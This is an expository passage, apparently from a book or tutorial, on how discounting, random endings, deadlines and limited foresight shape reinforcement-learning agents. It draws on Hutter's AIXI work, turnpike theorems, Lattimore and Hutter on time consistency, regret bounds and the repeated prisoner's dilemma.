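Adding up these contributions gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted sum. If the continuation probability is 0.9 and the reward is 1 per step, the agent lives for ten steps on average. Its expected total reward is therefore 10, the same as the discounted sum with a factor of 0.9.

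Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) prove this result in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* and credit it to Derman (1970). They conclude that, on this reading, a discounted problem with an infinite horizon is finite with probability one, though the agent's life can be arbitrarily long. The sum has no last term because no step is certain to be the last. This is why Boutilier and colleagues count the risk of a breakdown among the reasons to discount. Sidgwick could accept this reason too, since he allowed a person to give a later moment less weight if it was less certain.

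Basu and Mitra, who proved the impossibility theorem about patient utility functions, remarked that even if the world is sure to end, not knowing when leaves us with an infinite decision problem. For example, an agent that plans for only 50 steps has no plan for the 51st. If each step has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the agent has about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that step.

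Discounting and a random ending are equivalent only on average. An agent with a reward of 1 per step and a 10 per cent chance of ending after each step has a 10 per cent chance of a total of 1 and a 12 per cent chance of a total above 20. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no random ending, the sum is always 10. Someone who would accept a lower average in return for a more predictable total can't treat the two as interchangeable.

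### A chance of ending that changes with age

A constant factor γ describes an agent whose chance of ending is the same at every step. But a machine may become more likely to fail as it wears out. If the agent knows how its chance of ending changes, the weight of each reward is the product of all the continuation probabilities before it. With continuation probabilities of 0.99 and then 0.9, the first three weights are 1, 0.99 and 0.891, which are not successive powers of a single number.

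An agent with such weights can still be time-consistent. When it reaches a later step, it divides all the remaining weights by the probability of reaching that step. This leaves their proportions unchanged, so the plan that looked best at the start still looks best. Hutter shows that this works for any weights that are tied to fixed dates and have a finite sum. The agent becomes inconsistent when its discount rate varies with the length of the delay and it restarts the same list of weights every day, as a present-biased person does.

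Age-dependent weights also change how far ahead the agent looks. Its effective horizon at step k is the number of steps until at most half of the weight from step k onwards remains. The first and last columns below follow Hutter, who numbers the steps from 1.

| Weight of the reward at step k | Corresponding chance of ending after step k | Effective horizon at step k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step m, then 0 | None before step m, then certain | About half the remaining steps |
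| γᵏ | Always 1 − γ | Constant |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | 2/(k + 2) | k |
| 1/(k ln²k) | Slightly more than 1/k, for large k | Roughly k² |

In the third row, the weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k. The sum from step 2k onwards is half that, so the effective horizon is k. An agent that reaches step 10 has a 17 per cent chance of ending right after it, while one that reaches step 98 has a 2 per cent chance, so the agent looks further ahead the longer it has lasted. Hutter likes these weights because nobody has to choose a time-scale in advance. He also suggests that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have lived.

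A growing horizon helps an agent that has to learn. Suppose it plays two slot machines and does not know which pays better. With a constant discount factor, it may settle permanently on the worse machine, because the information from further trials would come too late to make up for the reward given up to get it. Hutter reports that weights of 1/k² avoid this problem.

### A chance of ending that depends on the agent

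The derivation assumed that the agent's choices do not affect when it stops, which is often false. Ribera Borrell and colleagues give the example of a robot that tries to reach a target in a noisy environment. Its run ends when it arrives, so the run's length depends on its policy.

When a run ends at an unknown date, its expected undiscounted total reward equals the expected number of steps multiplied by the average reward per step, with the average taken over all the steps of many runs. A policy that earns 2 per step and lasts for 5 steps on average is worth 10, while one that earns 1.5 and lasts for 10 is worth 15. If a modeller instead gives both policies an endless life and a discount factor of 0.9, their values become 20 and 15, and the ranking reverses. Run length also affects how an algorithm learns. It appears in the formula for the algorithm's adjustments to the policy, and leaving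 it out changes their size by an amount that varies as the policy changes. In one set of experiments, algorithms that accounted for run length improved faster in most cases.

A small example in Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* has the same moral. At each step, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a dangerous action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the agent's life before the reward arrives. The agent also discounts, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the dangerous one is worth

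2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

A modeller who left out the danger would value the dangerous policy at 2 and recommend it. Lowering the discount factor for both actions would not help, because only one is dangerous. The discount factor has to vary with the action, as in Pitis's framework.

### An unknown chance of ending

An agent may also not know its chance of ending. Suppose that the chance is either 1 per cent per step or 10 per cent per step, that it never changes, and that the agent considers the two equally likely. The probability of reaching step n, and therefore the weight of the reward there, is

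½ × 0.99ⁿ + ½ × 0.9ⁿ

The effective discount rate at step n is the percentage by which the weight falls between that step and the next.

| Step | Weight | Effective rate | Weight at a constant 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 3.5% | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 2.2% | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 1.1% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.0% | 0.003 |

The discount rate starts at 5.5 per cent, the average of the two possible risks. It falls because a distant reward matters only if the agent survives to collect it, and an agent that survives for 50 steps almost certainly faces the lower risk. A constant discount factor is therefore wrong. For example, a reward of 4 at step 50 is worth 1.22 now, but an agent that discounted at 5.5 per cent throughout would value it at 0.24 and wrongly prefer an immediate reward of 1.

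No other constant rate fits either. A rate of about 1.8 per cent gives a constant stream the right total of 55, but it makes the reward at step 10 worth 0.83 of its size instead of 0.63.

These falling rates do not make the agent change its mind if it learns from its survival. At the start, it prefers a reward of 1.03 at step 51 to a reward of 1 at step 50, because the rate between those steps is only 1.1 per cent. When it reaches step 50, it is 99 per cent sure that it faces the lower risk, so it still prefers to wait. If it ignored its survival and went back to even odds, it would apply a rate of 5.5 per cent and take the earlier reward.

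The risk also has to be the same at every step. If it were instead drawn afresh each time, with 1 and 10 per cent equally likely, the agent would learn nothing about the next step from having survived, and a constant rate of 5.5 per cent would be correct.

Economists use similar mathematics for uncertain interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers investments that pay off so late that nobody can yet know the appropriate return on capital. He concludes that planners should discount the most distant benefits at the lowest rate they consider possible. In the table, that rate is 1 per cent, and it determines almost everything after step 50. But Weitzman's uncertainty is about the return on capital, which an agent doesn't learn simply by surviving.

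Human choices also seem to fit falling rates. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, observes that a known, constant risk of losing a reward justifies a constant discount rate, but that people in experiments discount as though the risk fell with delay. His explanation relies on uncertainty about the risk. As Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains, Sozou assumes an exponential distribution over possible hazard rates, which are risks per unit of time. Lower rates are then more likely than higher ones. If the average rate is k, the weight of a reward after a delay of t is

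1/(1 + kt)

With an average rate of 0.1 per day, the weight is 1/2 after 10 days and 1/11 after 100 days. If the rate were known to be 0.1, the weights would be about 0.37 and 0.00005.

This can justify impatience about short delays, but it doesn't excuse someone who plans to wait and then takes the earlier reward. After 30 days, she has evidence that the risk is lower than she first thought, so she has more reason to wait than before.

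A life that is certain to end can have an infinite expected total if rewards keep doubling. Under Sozou's distribution, this happens even with a constant reward and no further discounting, because very low rates allow such long lives that the agent's average lifespan is infinite. If the agent knows that the rate is at least 0.001 per day, its average lifespan is at most 1,000 days, and the expected total from a constant reward is finite. That total becomes infinite again if the agent assigns even a small probability to a rate of zero.

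### Hypotheses that stop predicting

In AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, endings arise because some of the programs that simulate its possible environments stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so the agent has to include them. The probabilities it gives to its possible next perceptions may therefore add up to less than 1. For example, if there are only two possible perceptions, it might give them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves 0.2 missing.

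In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They call this death because an agent that receives no further perceptions can take no further actions. They prove that the agent chooses exactly as it would if the missing 0.2 led to a state where the reward is always 0. On this reading, AIXI's calculations already include a chance of ending.

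Because the reward after death is fixed at 0, it matters where zero lies on the reward scale, as before. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some action has a positive value. If all its rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward therefore makes an agent that avoids death choose it instead.

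Survival can also mislead the agent. For any dangerous environment, AIXI also considers a safe one that is identical except that the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a risk, it becomes more confident in the safe version relative to the dangerous one. Suppose the true chance of dying is 10 per cent per step, and the agent initially considers 10 per cent and zero equally likely. If it survives 20 steps, its estimate of the risk falls to about 1.1 per cent. Its reasoning is correct, since only 12 per cent of agents would survive that long in the dangerous environment, but the agents that die cannot revise their estimates upwards. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows eventually goes to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, because it never jumps and so never gets evidence to the contrary.

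Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability is related to death, and know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of dying. A program may stop producing output because it is a poor model of the world. They propose to treat the missing 0.2 as ignorance, which means that the agent considers every way of distributing it among possible futures and values each policy by its expected utility under the worst of these distributions.

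If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future gives 0 forever, so the two readings agree. They can disagree in the example with the dangerous action, where rewards are 1 or 2. Always choosing the dangerous action is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance, because the worst future still gives 1 per step. The safe policy is worth 1 on both readings, so the agent's choice depends on which reading its designer adopts.

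One advantage of the ignorance reading is that adding a constant to every reward does not change how policies rank, so negative rewards do not make the agent seek its own end. A technical advantage is that, for suitable utility functions, an algorithm can approximate a policy's value ever more closely from below. This is not generally possible on the death reading if rewards can be negative.

Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Ray Solomonoff's alternative is to ignore programs that have stopped and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The 0.5 and 0.3 would become 0.625 and 0.375, and the agent would not expect to die at all.

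The doubts about the death reading seem justified, because a program's failure to predict the next perception is not evidence that there won't be one. A designer who wants the agent to account for its own breakdown can include environments in which it breaks down and specify the reward that follows. The equivalence between discounting and random endings doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires only that the agent have some probability of stopping.

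### A latest possible date

Sometimes an agent doesn't know when it will end but knows the latest possible date. For example, a robot may have a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each day and a battery that cannot last beyond day 1,000. Rewards after that day should have a weight of zero, but the infinite sum gives those rewards small positive weights, so it is only an approximation.

The size of the error is easy to bound. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R, and that we keep only the first T rewards, from r₀ to the one just before step T. The part that we leave out is

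γᵀrₜ + γᵀ⁺¹rₜ₊₁ + γᵀ⁺²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step T. Replacing every reward by R can only make this larger, so it is at most

γᵀR(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γᵀR/(1 − γ)

If γ is the probability of continuing after each step, then γᵀ is the chance of reaching step T, and R/(1 − γ) is the most the agent could expect to receive from then on.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the bound is 100 × 0.99ᵀ. This is below 0.01 when 0.99ᵀ is below 0.0001, which happens from T = 917 onwards. The number of steps needed rises quickly as γ approaches 1:

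| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Steps needed for an error below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 11,508 |

The bound also limits the harm from using the wrong horizon. Suppose an agent will live for exactly T steps but follows the policy with the highest infinite sum. Cutting that policy off at T lowers its value by no more than the bound. No other policy has a higher infinite sum, and cutting a policy off can't raise its value. So the agent's discounted total over those T steps falls short of the best possible total by no more than the bound. For the robot with the battery, the bound is about 0.004.

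The bound depends on the rewards having a known maximum. If rewards start at 1 and grow by 0.5 per cent per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, those after the first 917 steps add about 1.9 to the discounted sum. If rewards never exceeded 1, they would add at most 0.01.

### When a cosmic deadline matters

With a constant discount factor, the remaining weight halves with each effective horizon that passes. A deadline ten effective horizons away therefore cuts off only about a thousandth of the total weight. Luu and colleagues estimate that the universe will end in 20 billion years, which would hardly matter to an agent with an effective horizon of 2 billion years or less.

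The deadline matters if the agent discounts much more slowly. If the chance of ending is one in a trillion per year, 98 per cent of the total weight falls after the 20 billion years. An infinite sum would then give most of its weight to rewards the agent can never receive.

Rates that fall with age can have a similar effect. Suppose a 100-year-old agent gives year k a weight of either 1/(k(k + 1)) or 1/(k ln²k). The total weight is finite in both cases, but the share of the remaining weight that lies beyond the deadline is about one part in 200 million in the first case and about a fifth in the second. Without discounting, the deadline turns an infinite total into a finite one, so the agent can't ignore it.

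A deadline that is negligible now will matter later, because the bound grows as fewer steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, it rises from 0.01 with 917 steps left to about 90 with ten steps left. An agent that knows its last date must eventually stop relying on the infinite sum.

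## A single agent with a deadline or limited foresight

An agent can avoid the infinite sum by counting rewards only up to a fixed deadline, or by always counting just the next h rewards, so that its horizon moves forward with each step. A deadline makes the agent's policy more complicated, and an agent with a moving horizon can end up with no reward.

### A rule for each step

Suppose a machine is either working or broken. A working machine gives a reward of 2 per step and has a 10 per cent chance of breaking at the end of the step. If the machine is broken, the agent can work by hand for a reward of 1, or spend the step repairing the machine for a reward of −2. The agent does not discount future rewards. The table shows the agent's expected total reward when the machine is broken, for each action it can take now, assuming that it chooses well afterwards.

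| Steps left | Work by hand now | Repair now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.44 |
| 6 | 6.44 | 7.10 |

These numbers come from backward induction. On the last step a repair is useless, so the agent works by hand. The values with two steps left follow from the values with one step left, and so on. A repair is worthwhile only if at least five steps remain, so the best policy depends on the number of steps left as well as the state of the machine. An agent that starts with a working machine and ten steps can expect 17.3 from the best policy, 16.7 if it always repairs and 16.5 if it never does.

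*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents a finite-horizon policy as a list of decision rules, one for each step. With two states and 1,000 steps, the rules have 2,000 entries in total. A modeller can combine them into a single rule by adding the number of steps left to the description of the state, but this multiplies the number of states by 1,000. Sometimes the deadline is central to the problem. For example, factories make many medicines and speciality chemicals in batches, and the quality and yield at the end of the batch matter most.

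With an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor, the agent's decision problem depends on its current state but not on the date. An agent with a broken machine faces the same problem after one step as after a million. With finitely many states and actions, it can therefore act optimally by always taking the same action in a given state. With γ = 0.9, the agent in the example always repairs the machine.

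### Turnpikes

If the deadline is far away, the finite-horizon agent usually starts as the infinite-horizon agent would. Economists and mathematicians call such results turnpike theorems, after the American word for a toll motorway. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) explains the name using a highway map with entrance and exit ramps. The agent joins the best long-run path, follows it for most of the time and leaves it near the end.

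Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. The infinite-horizon values W satisfy

W(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × E[W(s′)]

where s is the present state, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a there, and s′ is the next state. The finite-horizon values come from using the same equation repeatedly:

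1. Start with whatever each state is worth at the deadline. Each use of the equation then adds one step to the horizon.
2. Each use also multiplies the largest difference from the infinite-horizon values by at most γ, so the differences shrink towards zero.
3. Because there are finitely many states and actions, some smallest positive gap separates the best actions from the worse ones in the infinite-horizon problem.
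4. Once every difference is less than half that gap, an action that is worse in the infinite-horizon problem can no longer look best.

In the machine example with γ = 0.9, an agent with a deadline repairs the machine whenever at least six steps remain. If it has 1,000 steps, it follows the infinite-horizon policy for the first 995.

The theorem also holds if the agent receives something of value at the deadline. Suppose a buyer will then pay 10 for a working machine and nothing for a broken one. With one step left, the agent now repairs a broken machine to sell it. With two steps left, it works by hand first and then repairs the machine, so the machine cannot break again before the sale. With three or more steps left, it repairs the machine at once, as the infinite-horizon agent would.

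If two actions are tied in the infinite-horizon problem, a deadline can break the tie however distant it is. With γ = 0.5, the streams 1, 0, 3, 0, 3, … and 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, … both have a discounted sum of exactly 2. The first stream is better if the deadline falls after an odd number of steps, and the second is better if it falls after an even number. This rarely matters, because the difference between the two sums up to the deadline halves with each extra step.

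Piunovskiy also proves a turnpike theorem without discounting. The theorem requires that, as the horizon grows, each extra step adds nearly the same amount to the best total from every starting state. In the machine example this amount approaches 18/11, or about 1.64, and the agent's early decisions are then those that maximise its average reward. If the condition fails, the early decisions may keep changing as the horizon grows.

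### A prize that grows until the agent claims it

Both theorems assume finitely many states. The next example has infinitely many, because the state includes the size of a prize. The prize is worth 1 at the first step and grows by 1 each step until the agent claims it. The agent can claim it only once and receives no other reward.

Suppose the agent does not discount and always counts the next five rewards, including the present one. At step 1 it can claim a prize worth 1 now or 5 at step 5, so it waits. At step 2 it can claim a prize worth 6 by waiting until step 6, so it waits again. The largest prize it considers is always four steps away, so it never claims the prize, although it makes no mistake about the facts. An agent that looked a million steps ahead would also wait forever.

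| Agent | Claims the prize | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the next five rewards, no discounting | Never | 0 |
| Deadline after step 100, no discounting | At step 100 | 100 |
| Infinite horizon, γ = 0.85 | At step 6 | 6 |

The agent with a deadline waits until its last step and then claims the prize, because the prize can't grow any further before the deadline. The discounting agent weighs the growth of the prize against the discount for waiting. At step 5, a prize of 6 one step later is worth 6 × 0.85 = 5.1, so it waits. At step 6, a prize of 7 one step later is worth 5.95, which is less than the 6 it can claim immediately, so it claims the prize, as it had planned from the start.

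The discount factor saves this agent, and the infinite horizon does not. An undiscounted agent with an infinite horizon has no best date to claim the prize, while the agent with the five-step window would also claim it at step 6 if it discounted at 0.85. (In the Procrastinator's Peril, the delay came from a conflict between two discount factors and had nothing to do with a short window.)

The same failure can occur when rewards are bounded. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show that an agent that looks two steps ahead waits forever when the prizes are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which never reach 1. They point out that programs for games such as chess routinely search a fixed number of moves ahead. This seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games have rewards like these. Chess programs also add an estimate of how good the position is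 where the search stops. If that estimate were exactly the infinite-horizon value, looking one step ahead would be enough.

### Which agents keep their plans

Lattimore and Hutter identify exactly which ways of weighting rewards make an agent time-consistent. They let the agent use a new list of weights at every step. Let d(k, t) be the weight that it gives, at step k, to the reward at step t. The agent keeps its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

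d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

In other words, the weights of the remaining dates must stay in the same proportions. The age-dependent weights described earlier meet this condition. If the proportions change, the agent will abandon its plan in some environment. Suppose the agent first gives two dates equal weight and later gives the earlier one twice the weight of the other. If it can choose between a reward of 0.6 at the earlier date and 0.8 at the later one, it first plans to wait for the 0.8 but then takes the 0.6.

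An agent with a fixed deadline passes this test because it always gives every date up to the deadline a weight of 1. The agent with the five-step window fails because at step 1 it gives step 5 a weight of 1 and step 6 a weight of 0, but at step 2 it gives both a weight of 1.

The theorem gives its strongest result for agents whose weights depend only on the length of the delay. Let w₀, w₁, w₂, … be the weights for delays of 0, 1, 2, …. At step 1, the rewards at steps 2 and 3 have weights w₁ and w₂. At step 2, the same rewards have weights w₀ and w₁. Consistency requires the ratio between the two weights to be the same at both steps, so w₂/w₁ = w₁/w₀, and the same argument applies to every later pair. The weights must therefore be 1, γ, γ² and so on, as the economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955.

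An agent that always treats a given delay the same way and keeps its plans must have an infinite horizon if it gives any weight to the next step, because it then gives some weight to every later step. This seems a better argument for the infinite sum than any claim about living forever, because it also applies to agents that will die. But an agent that knows its end date has a good reason to treat the same delay differently as that date approaches.

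Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the agent's loss using its weights at the first step, and bound that loss by adding up the changes in its weights over time. Rounding errors in a discount factor are therefore harmless, and so is a limited window if it is long and the agent also discounts. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a window of 917 steps, their formula gives a loss of at most about 0.02, which is twice the truncation bound for the same number of steps.

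### Planning around a change of mind

An agent that expects to change its mind can take this into account. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can take a reward of 4 now and nothing afterwards, or take 1 now and choose again at step 2. At step 2, it can take 3 and nothing later, or take 1 and then 3 at step 3. At the start, its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, its weights for steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1.

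| Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value of the rest at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The agent would like the third stream, but if it passes up the 4, it will choose the second stream at step 2. An agent that overlooks this ends up with a stream it values at 5, while one that foresees it takes the 4 at once.

Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. They prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own, even if the game has no last step. But there may be several such sets, with different rewards. With the prize that grows by 1 and a window of two steps, one solution is to claim the prize at any odd step, which yields 1, and another is to claim it at any even step, which yields 2. Both are better than waiting forever, but the theory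 doesn't determine which one the agent will follow. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

### Horizons for a universal agent

A designer who builds a robot for one job can choose a horizon to suit it. AIXI has to handle every computable environment, so it has no single job to determine its horizon. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model, and he is uneasy about every option in the table. The moving window comes from his later article on average reward.

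| Horizon | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Gives the right total if the lifetime is known | It is usually unknown, because people may run an agent for longer if it does well |
| Constant discount factor | Suits a constant chance of survival | Someone has to choose the time-scale |
| Moving window of constant length | Keeps the calculation manageable | The agent may abandon its plans |
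| Horizon proportional to age | Needs no time-scale and may be enough in practice | It limits the agent's foresight from the start |
| Limit of longer and longer lifetimes | Has no number to choose | The agent may postpone its reward forever |

Under the last option, the agent finds, for each possible lifetime, the action that would be best now, and then takes an action that is best for infinitely many lifetimes. If there are finitely many actions, at least one such action always exists, but it can be a terrible choice.

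Hutter illustrates the danger with an agent that can earn holidays. If it works for s days in a row, it can then take s² days off. Each working day gives a reward of 0 and each day off gives 1. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent does best to work for 10 days and take the other 100 off, for a total reward of 100. If it alternated between two days of work and four days off, it would get only about 73. With a longer lifetime, the best plan starts with a longer period of work. In the limit of an infinite lifetime, the agent works forever and gets no reward. Average reward does not solve the problem, because of the defects described earlier.

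In 2003 he preferred to give step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints k. These weights have a finite sum and require no time-scale, but they shrink so slowly that the agent's effective horizon eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon mattered. He thought any horizon might do if it was large enough and simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16) steps, but also that the choice might turn out to be a central problem for planning. He conjectured that the infinite limit gives correct behaviour in environments that meet certain conditions. The holiday example may violate those conditions because its rewards depend on actions in the distant past.

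### Computing with an infinite horizon

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no program can compute AIXI's actions exactly, whether the agent's lifetime is finite or infinite. If a program could, an environment could run the same program and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent did what the program predicted, and a reward of 1 at every step after its first deviation. AIXI would learn to expect almost nothing from continuing as before. But it would always assign this environment some positive probability, so it would expect more from deviating, which contradicts the assumption that the program predicts its actions.

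(Any single finite lifetime needs only a finite list of best actions, and some program contains that list. The result for finite lifetimes therefore concerns a single program that would work for every lifetime.)

A weaker standard is limit computability, which requires a program's answers to settle eventually on the right one, although nobody can tell when they have. An agent with a finite lifetime can meet this standard if it only has to come within some small margin of the best value. An infinite-horizon agent may fail to meet it under Hutter's original definition, because that definition counts rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original definition values the first action at 0 and recommends the second.

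Leike and Hutter correct this by counting every reward the agent receives, whether or not its history continues. The infinite-horizon agent then also meets the weaker standard to within any chosen margin. Exactly optimal agents are harder to compute with either horizon, because a program may have to determine whether two actions are exactly tied.

The task is much easier if the agent knows its environment. Suppose the environment never ends, and a program can calculate its probabilities and the discount weights. A program can then find a nearly optimal action by ignoring rewards so distant that they have almost no weight. By these measures, an infinite horizon with discounting is no harder to compute than a finite lifetime.

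### Learning before time runs out

A deadline also affects how much reward an agent should give up to learn. Suppose slot machine A always gives a reward of 0.5. Machine B has a 0.1 probability of always giving 1, and otherwise always gives 0, so a single try reveals what it will always give. Trying B lowers the expected reward at that step by 0.4 and raises it at every later step by 0.05. Without discounting, the try is worthwhile only if more than eight steps follow it. With an infinite horizon, it is worthwhile only if γ is above 8/9, or about 0.889.

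Researchers often assess a learning algorithm by whether its behaviour eventually becomes optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit-computable agent with a weak guarantee of this kind, namely that its average shortfall from the best attainable value tends to zero. No such guarantee makes sense for an agent with a known last step, because the agent may reach that step before its behaviour becomes optimal. The guarantee is also of little use for an agent that might stop, because an algorithm that chose at random for the first trillion steps and then started learning could still satisfy it.

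A finite-time regret bound is more informative. Regret is the difference between the total reward of the best policy in some set and the total reward the agent gets. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 10√T over T steps. After 10,000 steps, the agent has lost at most 1,000, or 0.1 per step, and after a million steps, at most 0.01 per step. For the first 100 steps the bound is trivial, because no agent can lose more than 1 per step. A designer with a deadline can therefore see whether the algorithm is guaranteed to learn in time.

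Such bounds usually assume that the agent can recover from its early mistakes. Some mistakes are irreversible, though, and Hutter gives the example of losing an arm. If one of two unmarked doors leads to a permanent trap, no algorithm can guarantee small regret against a policy that happens to choose the other door.

### Agents that never stop learning

Irreversibility is also central to a recent criticism of the expected sum. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) consider agents that must keep learning because the world is too complex for them ever to master. They argue that researchers should not evaluate such agents by their expected sum of rewards. To estimate that sum, a researcher must either return the agent to its starting point many times or assume that the agent can undo the effects of its past actions, but the real world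 allows neither resetting nor undoing.

They criticise how researchers judge an agent, but they still assume that the agent's goal satisfies the axioms of Bowling and colleagues and that the agent tries to maximise a discounted sum. Similarly, a student could aim to learn as much as possible over a lifetime, even if no examiner could measure the total.

The alternative they propose is hindsight rationality, an idea from game theory. It asks whether the agent would have done better, in the situations it actually met, if it had systematically changed its behaviour. They call such a change a deviation. The simplest deviation replaces whatever the agent does with one fixed policy. The regret for a deviation is the average, over steps t = 1 to T, of

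(expected discounted reward from step t with the deviation) − (expected discounted reward from step t without it)

Each expected reward covers enough steps for the discount weights to become very small. An agent is hindsight rational relative to a set of deviations if its regret for each deviation tends to zero as T grows.

The agent that waits forever as the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on fails this test. It could claim at least 1/2 at any step but gets nothing by waiting, so its regret never falls below 1/2.

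The test is also fairer to an agent that makes an early mistake. Suppose a robot falls into a ditch on its first day. On the road it could have earned 1 per step, but in the ditch no policy earns more than 0.2. However well the robot adapts, its regret relative to the best policy from the start keeps growing by at least 0.8 per step. Under the new measure, its regret tends to zero if it learns to earn 0.2.

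One objection is that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. Bowling and Elelimy reply that if the agent chooses its policies with enough randomness, a researcher can estimate this by giving more weight to the occasions when the agent happened to act as the deviation would have required. Another objection is that an agent that had deviated earlier would have met different situations. They accept this but hold the situations fixed, because they want to judge how well the agent responds to the situations it is in.

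The third objection is that the measure cannot rank agents, because different agents meet different situations. Its proponents call this objection fair and concede that leaderboards may still need the expected discounted sum. The objection is serious in the ditch example, where a robot that falls in and adapts can do as well on this measure as one that stays on the road, since the effect of a single bad day on the average disappears as T grows. Hindsight rationality can therefore test whether an agent adapts, but an owner choosing between two robots also needs to know which one is likely to end up in a ditch.

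The proposal also relies on infinity, because its guarantee applies as T grows without limit. An agent with a known deadline instead needs a bound on its regret by that date.

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, also question the expected sum for agents that keep learning, but for a different reason: they want the agent to consider risk as well as its average result. They argue that a risk measure with a fixed end date N does not suit such an agent, because nothing the agent observes after N can affect the measure. If N grows without limit, the agent would need infinite memory to calculate the measure. They therefore propose measures of long-run performance that an agent can calculate from finite experience.

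They also reject measures that build up the total risk one step at a time, arguing that such measures must be time-consistent and so prevent new observations from changing the agent's mind. This second argument is less convincing, because a time-consistent agent can still revise its plans when it learns something new.

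## Cooperation and exchange with and without a last period

A single agent with a distant deadline usually starts out acting as it would with an infinite horizon. But when agents respond to each other, a deadline, however distant, can change what they do from the first step. For example, two players who could cooperate in an endless game may be unable to cooperate at all in a game of a million rounds.

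### Permanent punishment

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, Ann's reward comes first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann gets more by defecting, whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Ben is in the same position. If they play once, both defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

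Now suppose that they play every day forever and each maximises a discounted sum. Both follow a policy of permanent punishment: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. If Ann always cooperates, she gets 3 per day, which totals 3/(1 − γ). If she defects today, she gets 5 today and 1 on every later day. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. With γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 to Ann and defection 14. With γ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.67, so she defects.

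When γ is at least 1/2, permanent punishment by both players is an equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing only their own policy. The threat is also credible, because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply is to defect too. Game theorists call an equilibrium perfect if it contains only credible threats.

Other threats are less credible. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, gives the example of tit-for-tat, a policy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. If Ben defects once and both then follow tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting, and Ann's rewards from the next day are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With γ = 0.9, punishing Ben this way is worth about 26.3 to Ann, so she would rather overlook his defection and return to cooperation, which is worth 30.

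The threshold of 1/2 also applies to players who do not discount future rewards but expect each round to be followed by another with probability γ, since a random ending has the same effect on their expected totals as discounting.

### The folk theorem

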